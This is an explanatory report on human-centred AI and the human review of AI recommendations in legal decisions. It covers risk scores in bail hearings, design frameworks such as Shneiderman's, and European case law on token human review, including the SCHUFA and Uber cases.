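# Human-centred AI and human review of AI recommendations in legal decisions

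## Human-centred AI, decision support and the human in the loop

Human-centred AI is a design approach that judges an AI system by what it does for people's abilities, control and rights. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022) describes the aim as technology that amplifies what people can do and keeps them in control, and he argues that even a highly automated system can achieve this. Schmager et al. (2023) point out in *Defining Human-Centered AI* that researchers have not agreed on a definition. The European Union (2024) has nonetheless used the term in law, referring to the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI in the opening recital of its AI Act, which regulates AI systems across the bloc.

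Courts have their own reason to use this language, because the people who come before them have a right to a decision by a court. In July 2026, the South African judge Ingrid Opperman addressed this right in constitutional terms in a family case, *FJL v TGO*. An acting judge's ruling in the dispute contained 11 discrepancies, including a reference to a case that does not exist. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) reports her reasoning that if a machine was the true decision-maker, the court had breached the right to a fair hearing.

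In October 2026, the judges of England and Wales committed themselves to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", citing judicial independence and public confidence in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. HMCTS, the agency that runs their courts, uses almost the same words in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) to reassure staff about their jobs.

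### Terms for the human's part

*Decision support* is an AI output (a score, recommendation, summary or draft) given to the person who makes the decision. A judge who reads a risk score before setting bail is using decision support. The *reviewer* is the judge, clerk or official who receives the output and may accept or change it.

With a *human in the loop*, no individual decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The American Arbitration Association introduced such an arrangement in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. As Milo describes it, an AI tool summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, the tool drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises the draft. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by default while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a benefits agency's software might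 send out award notices each night, and an official could stop one before it goes.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In practice, a person is in the loop if the file waits when they do nothing, and on the loop if the decision goes out anyway. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become, so the term describes the person's place in the procedure, not how much thought they give the decision.

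An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the AI recommendation, as when the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the arrestee on a promise to return. Review can also fail in two ways that people often confuse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a judge orders cash bail because of a high score, even though the defence has just shown that the score was based on a hearing somebody else missed. *Rubber-stamping* is approving recommendations without an examination that could have changed the result, as when an official approves sixty recommended refusals of benefit in an afternoon without opening a file. Even an official who distrusts the software can rubber-stamp if the workload leaves no time to examine the cases.

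The aim of review is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. For example, a judge might accept an accurate summary of the evidence but strike out the one authority in it that does not exist. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats both over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) as serious failures.

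It is hard to observe whether a reviewer relies on AI advice appropriately. If a judge forms a view before seeing the advice, a judge who was right can keep that view or switch to wrong advice, and a judge who was wrong can accept correct advice or reject it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts reliance into these four outcomes and adds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. A 90% agreement rate between a court's judges and its software is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges use it.

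### Three kinds of legal decision

European standards leave rulings on bail, sentencing and the merits of a claim to human judges. *Recital 61* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) allows AI to support judges but requires that final decision-making remain "a human-driven activity". The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which state that AI outputs should never bind a judge and that judges should be free to refuse AI suggestions altogether.

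Agencies make decisions on rights and benefits (such as pensions, visas and tax assessments), often in very large numbers, and some automate part or all of the work. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* lists the problems this raises for lawyers, including the legal basis for automated decisions, the use of AI where the law gives an official discretion, the difficulty of giving reasons when the model is opaque, and human review of a decision before it reaches a court. An agency can involve a human reviewer before it issues a decision or only after someone objects, but the second arrangement does not protect people who fail to object.

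Courts now use much of their generative AI for the preparatory work of clerks and lawyers. HMCTS (2026) lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation among the uses it is exploring. When CEPEJ surveyed its network of member states in October 2025, 46% of the 33 that replied confirmed that their courts used generative AI. They mentioned summarising and other editorial tasks most often, and none reported using it to estimate the outcome of a case. The United Nations (2025) found that courts, judges, prosecutors and lawyers sometimes use AI under formal guidance and sometimes on their own initiative.

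The distinction between preparing a decision and making it predates AI. In 1999 Milo, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of an arbitration award under the arbitrator's direction. The losing party learned this from the fee note and went to court, alleging that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed to the assistance, and the question was ultimately "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

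Software makes it harder to separate technical help from help with the decision itself. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, part of its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission treats a tool that transcribes hearings as technical help, but warns that this could change if the tool also picks out the key arguments. It draws a similar line between a keyword search of past cases and a system that reads the facts of a dispute and selects the precedents that fit. The distinction matters because a judge can reject a bad recommendation, but a judge who reads only a summary will not see the arguments it left out.

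### Risk scores and generated text

Legal reviewers mostly deal with two kinds of AI output, which go wrong in different ways. One is the *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, find that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, with a handful of inputs such as age and criminal history. They cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that if one arrestee went on to reoffend or miss court and another did not, the tools gave the first a higher score about two times in three. A judge can consider information the formula lacks, such as signs of remorse, but is also subject to distractions such as fatigue, which do not affect the formula.

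The other kind of output is text from a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of writing and uses them to produce new writing. Its characteristic fault is the *hallucination*, which CEPEJ describes as invented information that the system presents as fact. Milo cites reports from April 2026 that the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because hallucinated authorities showed that he had in effect delegated the decision to an AI tool.

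A reviewer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has no such check for a single risk score. Even if an arrestee rated high-risk comes to every hearing, the score may have been right, because many high-risk people do. Over thousands of cases, however, risk scores are easier to evaluate than legal opinions. Researchers can compare the scores with recorded arrests and missed hearings, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, is intrinsically difficult to measure. This is why most of the hard evidence about human review of AI in courts concerns risk scores, although courts are now adopting text tools.

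### A bail hearing from record to outcome

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrestee's first appearance chooses between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to go free. From 2017 to 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a hypothetical arrestee who has a pending charge, an old misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year.

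Human decisions shape a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores before anyone calculates them. The defendant's criminal history reflects decisions by police to arrest, prosecutors to charge and courts to convict. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors that the PSA draws from this history and the defendant's age. Race and gender are not among them. The factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violence.

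Staff in the clerk's office look up his record and run the calculation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) adds 1 point to his failure-to-appear total for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. If the missed hearing belongs to another man with the same name, the correct total is 2 and the correct score 3. If the clerk has overlooked a second missed hearing in the past two years, the total should be 6 and the score 5. The organisation forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and its *PSA Requirements* (2022) also obliges courts to show the result for every factor. A defence lawyer who sees these results can find the mistake and ask for a correction.

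A second formula converts the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, and people choose its rules as a matter of policy. Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the city's courts, sheriff and district attorney were among those who wrote the equivalent rules there. When officials move the threshold, they change the recommendation for arrestees near it, even though those arrestees' risk is the same.

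At the hearing, the judge has the printout and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer may add how long the man has lived in the county, where he works and whether he has family nearby. The score does not include these local ties, so the hearing is when the judge can consider them. The prosecutor may add details of the incident or of the man's record. The judge may then accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

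*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations. They differed in about 24% of cases when the judge saw the tool's printout and in 30% when the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the tool.

The judge's order does not fully determine whether an arrestee goes home. Some arrestees pay their cash bail and leave, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Among the 1,891 first hearings that Imai and colleagues analysed, about three quarters ended in a signature bond; 29% of arrestees later failed to appear, 28% committed a new offence and 6% a violent one. The failure-to-appear figure also depends on the court's response, since an absence counts only if the court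 issues a warrant or a similar order. If the judge required cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond.

The Dane County judge was a human in the loop, because no bond existed until the judge ordered it. Whether the principles of human-centred AI require a person in that position is a separate question from whether that person improves the decisions. People may want a human judge for the sake of accountability even where the judge predicts no better than a formula, and a careful reviewer may improve decisions that no principle required anyone to review. Testing whether the person improves decisions requires comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI on the same kind of case. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the tool alone tended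 to do worse than the judge.

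## What human-centred design principles ask for

Human-centred AI principles grew out of a dispute among engineers about how to divide work between people and machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed remote control of underwater vehicles and sorted the possible ways to divide the work into ten levels of automation. The table gives a hypothetical legal example of each level.

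| Level | What the computer does | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A judge sets bail from the paper file |
| 2 | Offers every option | Software lists every sentence the statute allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software lists the sentences most common in similar cases |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends a signature bond |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Software issues a refusal when an official clicks "approve" |
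| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Notices go out at midnight unless an official stops them |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Software fines late filers and sends an official the list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The official can look up the fines but gets no list |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The official hears only of fines the software marks as unusual |
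| 10 | Acts without the person | No official can see or stop the fines |

Level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 puts one on the loop. Because the levels form a single line, more automation always means less human control. The car industry's six levels of self-driving follow the same pattern. Shneiderman printed this one-line picture in his own textbooks before he came to think it misled designers. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

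Later researchers refined the scale. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues separated four stages of a task: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The separation suits courts, which could automate the search for a defendant's record almost completely and still leave the choice of bond to the judge. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) note in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* that Mica Endsley extended the scale to 12 levels.

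The scale's larger gap for legal purposes is that "the person" in the table always means the operator. An automatic fine is therefore at level 7 whether or not the person fined can appeal.

### Control and automation on separate axes

In a 2020 paper, Shneiderman put automation on one axis and human control on another, which gives four quadrants. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either. Playing the piano combines low automation with high control, because people want to do it themselves. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low control, because they have to act before anyone could step in. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the exposure and focus automatically, but the photographer sees the picture first and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

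Shneiderman claims that good design can increase both automation and human control. Designers can hand more of a task to the machine once it is predictable, like moving a lift, but he thinks high automation needs high human control when tasks are complex and poorly understood and their circumstances vary. Bail and sentencing fit that description. He places legal systems among "consequential applications", a middle category below life-critical systems such as aircraft. The advantage he sees in them is that a decision maker may have time to think about a recommendation, ask colleagues or look further into it.

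He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had too much automation, with a flight-control system that the manual did not mention and that pilots had not learned to switch off. Too much human control is dangerous because people make mistakes that a machine could block. On jet aircraft, for example, reverse thrusters engage only when a sensor detects that the plane is on the ground. The legal counterpart would be software that blocks a judge from entering a sentence above the statutory maximum, which would reduce the judge's control but still be human-centred.

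Shneiderman shows how much depends on design by describing four versions of a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief, one for each quadrant. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount. An automated version sets doses from sensor data, although the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third version has a trigger for the patient to squeeze, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdoses. His preferred version keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to set doses, explains the limits to the patient, and lets staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

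Designs for penalising late tax returns can be compared in the same way. In the crudest design, everyone who is late pays the same sum. A more automated design varies the sum with the length of the delay but has no information about the reason for it. In a third, an official sets each penalty by hand, within a cap. In the design closest to Shneiderman's preferred pump, software calculates the penalty and sends a warning letter before it takes effect. The taxpayer can reply with a reason, such as a stay in hospital, an official decides every case in which someone replies, and a supervisor monitors the error rate. Nobody approves the uncontested penalties, but the people involved can influence the result where their information matters. The main weakness is that taxpayers who never open the letter won't know to reply.

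Shneiderman adds six principles for the interface:

- consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise what they intend;
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter;
- rapid, incremental and reversible actions;
- informative feedback on each action;
- progress indicators;
- completion reports.

Most of these principles carry over easily to a tool that drafts judgments. The judge should see the evidence beside the draft, be able to undo a change, and know for certain whether an order has gone out. Reversibility is harder to apply because a judge can undo an edit but not a weekend that an arrestee has spent in jail. When a decision's effect is irreversible, there has to be a chance to correct the decision before it takes effect, and this is the best argument in the framework for a human in the loop.

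Shneiderman supports his proposed framework with examples of thermostats, lifts and cameras rather than with experiments. People who use these devices soon see the results of their choices, as when a resident turns up the thermostat and feels the room get warmer. A judge who orders cash bail gets no such feedback.

### Control beyond the single case

In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2020) later turned from the interface to the institutions around it, making 15 recommendations at three levels. For teams that build software, he recommends audit trails, software engineering workflows, verification and validation testing, bias testing and explainable user interfaces. For organisations, he recommends leadership commitment to safety, hiring and training oriented to safety, extensive reporting of failures and near misses, internal review boards, and alignment with industry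 practice. The other five recommendations concern independent oversight: government regulation, audits by accounting firms, insurers that compensate for failures, civil society groups that advance design principles, and professional bodies that write voluntary standards.

None of the 15 requires a person to approve each output, but many of them would change what happens to a defendant. Suppose a judge corrects a risk score that counted another man's missed hearing. The judge sees one case at a time and cannot tell whether the error is part of a pattern. In a court that reports near misses, someone also records the error, and after the fifth such report a review board might ask why the clerks' search returns the wrong people.

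This kind of oversight costs money. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a 2022 review of Shneiderman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the robotics researcher Angelique Taylor points out that the approach requires software engineers, designers, policymakers and a lot of time, which not every organisation has. A small county court is unlikely to have them, so the vendor or a state-wide court administration would have to do much of the work.

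Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, restates the framework and counts government regulation as a fourth level. He also describes a newer version, developed with a colleague, that keeps the organisation, the wider network of systems and society "in the loop" along with the individual. The reasoning is that a well-designed tool can still fail because of the institution around it. In a benefits agency, for example, a careful reviewer might do little good if managers reward staff only for speed.

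### The lists that practitioners use

Designers of everyday software more often work from a checklist. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 possible guidelines from industry, journalism and research and condensed them to 18. Forty-nine design practitioners then tested the list against 20 popular products. The table gives all 18 in shortened form.

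| When | Guidelines | What this could mean in a court |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what the system can do, and how well | The judge knows what the score predicts and how often it is wrong |
| During use | Time services to the context; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases | A draft describes men's and women's evidence in the same terms |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to invoke, dismiss and correct; limit the service when in doubt; make clear why the system did what it did | The judge can set a recommendation aside in one step and trace it to the record |
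| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from user behaviour; update cautiously; encourage detailed feedback; convey the consequences of user actions; provide global controls; notify users about changes | The court hears of an update before it changes any recommendation |

Some of these principles need care in a court. A music service that learns from its user's behaviour plays more of what the user likes, but a drafting tool that learned from a judge's past rulings could return the judge's own habits as if they were independent advice. The tool would also behave differently for defendants before different judges. Courts also need a higher standard of disclosure. The practitioners' example of making clear how well a system works was a music recommender's phrase "we think you'll like", which would not help a judge assess a risk score.

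The first draft of the list included two guidelines on telling the user when to take control and on falling back to a human where appropriate. Amershi and colleagues found few examples of either in the 13 products they inspected, and merged both into the guideline on limiting the service when in doubt. So one of the best-known checklists for human-AI interaction has no separate rule about human approval. This is unsurprising for email filters and navigation apps, but it is a reason not to treat the list as a standard for courts. The practitioners also judged whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, not whether following them improves decisions.

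Microsoft still offers the 18 guidelines in its *HAX Design Library*, with design patterns for applying them, and its researchers have since added work on over-reliance. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) gives product teams questions to work out what over-reliance would look like in their own product. In a companion report, *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) warn that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, so they insist on testing them with users.

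Microsoft has written separate principles for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less direction. Its *UX design for agents* recommends agents that are "(mostly) invisible", while also calling for full transparency. Invisibility would be a defect in a court, though it may be acceptable in a calendar tool, because a party cannot challenge the work of an agent that nobody knows was used.

ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, governs the process of design. Its principles require a team to start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings, involve users throughout, let users' evaluations drive the design, and repeat the work as needed. The team must also consider the whole user experience and bring together several disciplines. The 2019 edition replaced the 2010 edition, and in 2020 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR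 9241-810, on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. A court could follow the standard fully and still automate a decision completely. Following it would help the court discover practical faults early, for example that judges receive the printout a few seconds before the arrestee walks in.

The European Commission's expert group on AI came closest to the legal question. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. Agency means that people can make their own informed choices about AI systems, and the group linked it to the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal effects. It described three forms of oversight: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and a "human in command", who oversees the system's overall activity, including its legal and social effects, and can decide not to use it.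 The group thought that human intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. Where people can exercise less oversight, it wanted more testing and stricter governance. Under the separate requirement of accountability, it called for redress when a system causes unjust harm.

The group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, and Article 14 of the AI Act has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

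### Three legal tools in the quadrants

Shneiderman's axes are more useful to a court when applied to particular tools. The placements below are judgements, because there is no scale for measuring either axis.

| Tool | Automation | Reviewer's control | What would reduce that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for bail | Fairly low | High over the decision, low over the score | A rule or habit of following the recommendation |
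| Drafting assistant | High | High if the judge knows the record | Reading only the tool's summary |
| Automatic penalty with a right of appeal | High | Low until someone appeals | Appeals that only repeat the calculation |

The risk score in Dane County belongs in the quadrant with low automation and high control, since the formula was simple and the judge could ignore the result. The judge had full control over the decision but could not change how the score was calculated, including the weight the formula gave to a missed hearing.

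A drafting assistant does far more of the work and can still leave the judge in charge. Xu describes metaphors that Shneiderman proposed in 2022 to replace the image of AI as a teammate. The drafting assistant matches one of them, the "supertool", a powerful instrument that amplifies what its user intends and whose actions the user can reverse. This holds as long as the judge has an intention before the draft arrives. A judge who has not read the evidence and has no view of the case takes the intention from the tool too, which puts the arrangement in the quadrant with high automation and low control, even though the judge can edit every word.

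The automatic penalty starts in that quadrant. Shneiderman accepts low human control where a machine must act at once or where the task is well understood. There is always time for a human to consider a late-filing penalty, so only the second justification is available. It covers comparing two dates, but not deciding whether the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse, which depends on circumstances that vary without limit. The right of appeal helps only if the official who hears it can consider the excuse and cancel the penalty.

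### What approval can and cannot supply

For a legal decision, these principles mainly require control, understanding and recourse. Someone must be able to change the result and understand the AI's output well enough to know when to do so. The person affected must be able to have mistakes corrected.

A person who approves each case may supply all of this. The Dane County judge was well placed to do so, with the evidence at hand and a defence lawyer able to object on the spot. An official whose screen shows only a name, a recommended refusal and a button marked "approve" has the power to reject the recommendation but no information on which to base that decision. Recourse may even suffer, because if the refusal letter states that an official decided the claim, the claimant may never learn that there was software to complain about.

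An agency can also provide much of what the principles require without having a person approve each case. It can test the software before using it, explain each penalty in the notice, suspend payment during an appeal, and give the appeal to someone with full power to cancel the penalty. These steps protect people who object, but everyone else still depends on the quality of the testing.

The case for individual approval is much stronger in bail and sentencing. Detention is irreversible, the relevant facts vary between defendants, and some come out only at the hearing. Individual approval also means a judge can answer for the order, provided the judge made the decision. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl quote Shneiderman's view that humans are responsible for the actions of the technology they use, and Xu, who is more willing to call AI a collaborator, insists that humans keep ultimate authority. For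 a small penalty that the agency can refund with interest, the same principles support good testing and a real appeal at least as well as they support human approval of every notice.

### The judge and the person judged

Much of this guidance focuses on the person who uses the system. Taylor's review in Issues in Science and Technology describes human-centred thinking as starting from the system's users and from how useful and interpretable they find it. Amershi and colleagues limit their guidelines to AI features that the end user interacts with directly. In many of their examples this causes no difficulty, because the same person uses the product and lives with the result, as when a patient in pain squeezes the trigger of a pain pump. This is not the case in court, where the defendant may be jailed after a judge uses the tool.

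The judge's and the defendant's interests overlap a good deal. Both want an accurate record, and a judge who understands a score is better able to notice when it is wrong. But the judge has a full caseload and wants a printout that takes ten seconds to read, while the defendant wants it to list every factor and its source so that a lawyer can check them. The judge would like to dismiss a recommendation with one click, though a defendant whose release was recommended would prefer that the judge had to give a reason. Detailed logs may make the judge worry that colleagues or journalists will count overrides, but they may also be the defendant's only evidence of what went wrong. Taylor notes that audit trails can exonerate people who have been falsely accused.

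The difference is clearest in delegation. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl recall a debate in which the computer scientist Pattie Maes told Shneiderman that, even with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine, she would rather have someone else do it. That is reasonable for an engine, because the car's owner chooses to delegate and bears the risk. When an official hands a benefit claim to software, the claimant bears the risk without having been consulted.

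Describing a legal tool as having "high human control" is incomplete without specifying who has that control. An automatic penalty gives the official little control, but a good appeal process gives the person fined a fair amount. When a judge may freely ignore a risk score, the judge has a great deal of control, while the defendant has only what a lawyer can achieve by argument.

ISO 9241-210 uses the term "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" because it also covers effects on people who would not normally count as users. By that reasoning, a court testing a bail tool should involve defence lawyers and people who have been through a bail hearing, as well as judges and clerks. The expert group's guidelines go further, because the rights they protect belong to the people affected by a decision. Where a defendant's interests conflict with those of the tool's users, the defendant's have the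 stronger claim. A court gives judges control so that they can do justice to the parties, and a design that makes a judge's work more pleasant but harms the parties defeats that purpose.

### Whether attention survives automation

Some researchers doubt that Shneiderman's two axes are independent. They argue that people stop paying attention as the machine takes over more of the work. A designer can add any amount of automation and leave every control in place, but the controls help little if nobody is alert enough to use them.

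Sadeghian and Hassenzahl direct this objection at Shneiderman by name. They read the framework as leaving people mainly to monitor automation and occasionally correct it, which humans do badly because of boredom, fatigue, distraction and loss of skills. They cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues which found that higher levels of automation reduced people's sense of workload, but also their awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls this the automation conundrum: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when needed. Greater transparency may not solve the problem. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl expect that explaining everything during the process would overload people, and fear that it would create a "pseudo-accountability" in which they answer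 for things they could not really control.

Much of this research concerns driving and other tasks in which a person has seconds to react. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, who list loss of awareness and deskilling among six pitfalls of automation, also have mainly cars in mind. Legal work has the advantage of time to reflect, as Shneiderman observed, and a judge can adjourn, so the problem of the sudden takeover does not arise. Reviewers can still get bored, however, and a clerk checking the two-hundredth accurate summary of the month is in much the same position as a driver on an empty motorway. Experiments on automation bias test this directly and give the objection more support than the analogy with cars can.

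Human-centred design need not reduce the reviewer to a monitor, because it can give the reviewer part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved so that they remain aware of what is going on. A judge who writes down a provisional view before opening the software's draft does part of the work and has something to compare the draft with. Interface tests are needed to establish whether such arrangements catch more errors.

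Shneiderman himself lists vigilance and deskilling among the difficult unresolved questions, and calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. His claim that high automation and high control can coexist is therefore best read as describing what designers can achieve with effort. The objection holds against any court that installs the software, keeps the "reject" button and assumes that the judge has as much control as before.

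## What the law accepts as human involvement

Several legal systems apply different rules to a decision when no person really took part in it, and courts have examined what a reviewer did as well as who signed. A "reject" button therefore does not by itself satisfy the law. An early rule of this kind was a French data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A European directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right. That right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018.

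### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 covers a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A public agency will usually need a statute that permits the automation and protects the people affected. Automating decisions that use health or other sensitive data, such as those on disability benefits, also requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

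Europe's data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in guidelines they adopted in 2017, although the European Commission has since tried to change that interpretation. If Article 22 is a prohibition, an agency that automates refusals without a valid exception breaks the law even when no claimant complains.

Whether a decision counts as "solely" automated depends on the human involvement. Metikoš (2023) summarises the guidelines on this in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). The involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to depart from a recommendation lacks the authority, and an official who does not know what the score predicts lacks the competence.

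When police and criminal courts handle data to prosecute offences, a separate 2016 directive applies instead of the GDPR. A European bail score would therefore fall under that directive, whose Article 11 contains a similar prohibition.

Agencies often use scores bought from another organisation, which raises the question of who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated the scores and banks decided on the loans, so SCHUFA could argue that it had decided nothing. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score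 and SCHUFA, which could, claimed not to have taken a decision.

Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its officials refuse nearly every claim above a certain score. After SCHUFA, the contractor's scoring may fall under Article 22 even though an official signs each refusal. The court did not say how often officials must follow a score before they draw strongly on it, and the rate at which they agree with the score would be a poor measure of reliance. In Dane County, most of the judge's decisions that agreed with the tool would have been the same without it. To show that its officials do not draw strongly on a score, an agency needs some idea of what they would have decided without it.

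People subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put the claim to a regulator or court to decide, rather than refuse to answer.

### The Uber drivers' case

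The clearest judgment on token review concerns Uber, which closed the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated each flag, following internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

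On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says the protocols told staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not explain to the court how its staff had influenced these three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and the decision on whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

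Uber won on this point against the remaining driver because it had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Both courts had heard about the same two-person procedure. A description of how the team worked persuaded the first, but the second expected evidence of what the team had done in each driver's case. An agency can prepare for such a challenge by recording which documents the official opened, whom the official contacted and why the official agreed with the software. The interview is weaker evidence of human involvement than the ruling might suggest, because an official can listen politely to a claimant without intending to change the result. But it does give the official information that the software did not have.

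The finding also affected what Uber had to disclose because, as Metikoš explains, the court limited the right to information about an algorithm to solely automated decisions. The drivers could learn which factors counted in those decisions and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail to understand the reasons. Uber's trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. Metikoš also points out that Austria's regulator granted a similar request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

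The Amsterdam reading gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. If nobody challenges the arrangement, the organisation avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain. Using nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate is called *human-washing*. The person affected would struggle to prove that the review was a formality, because only the organisation has the necessary information.

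A later case against Uber depended on when the review took place. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million over decisions made between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

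Uber has appealed. It said, in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and it denied ever automating permanent deactivations. If the authority's view prevails, even a temporary block can be a significant decision, and a review that starts afterwards is too late. The appeal matters to benefits agencies because some may want to stop payments automatically while they investigate suspected fraud, and a claimant without savings might then miss that month's rent.

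### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR test applies to the decision, and an organisation can meet it with quite simple software and a conscientious official. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. The provider of a "high-risk" system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it (the *deployer*) must appoint people who are able to do so. These duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

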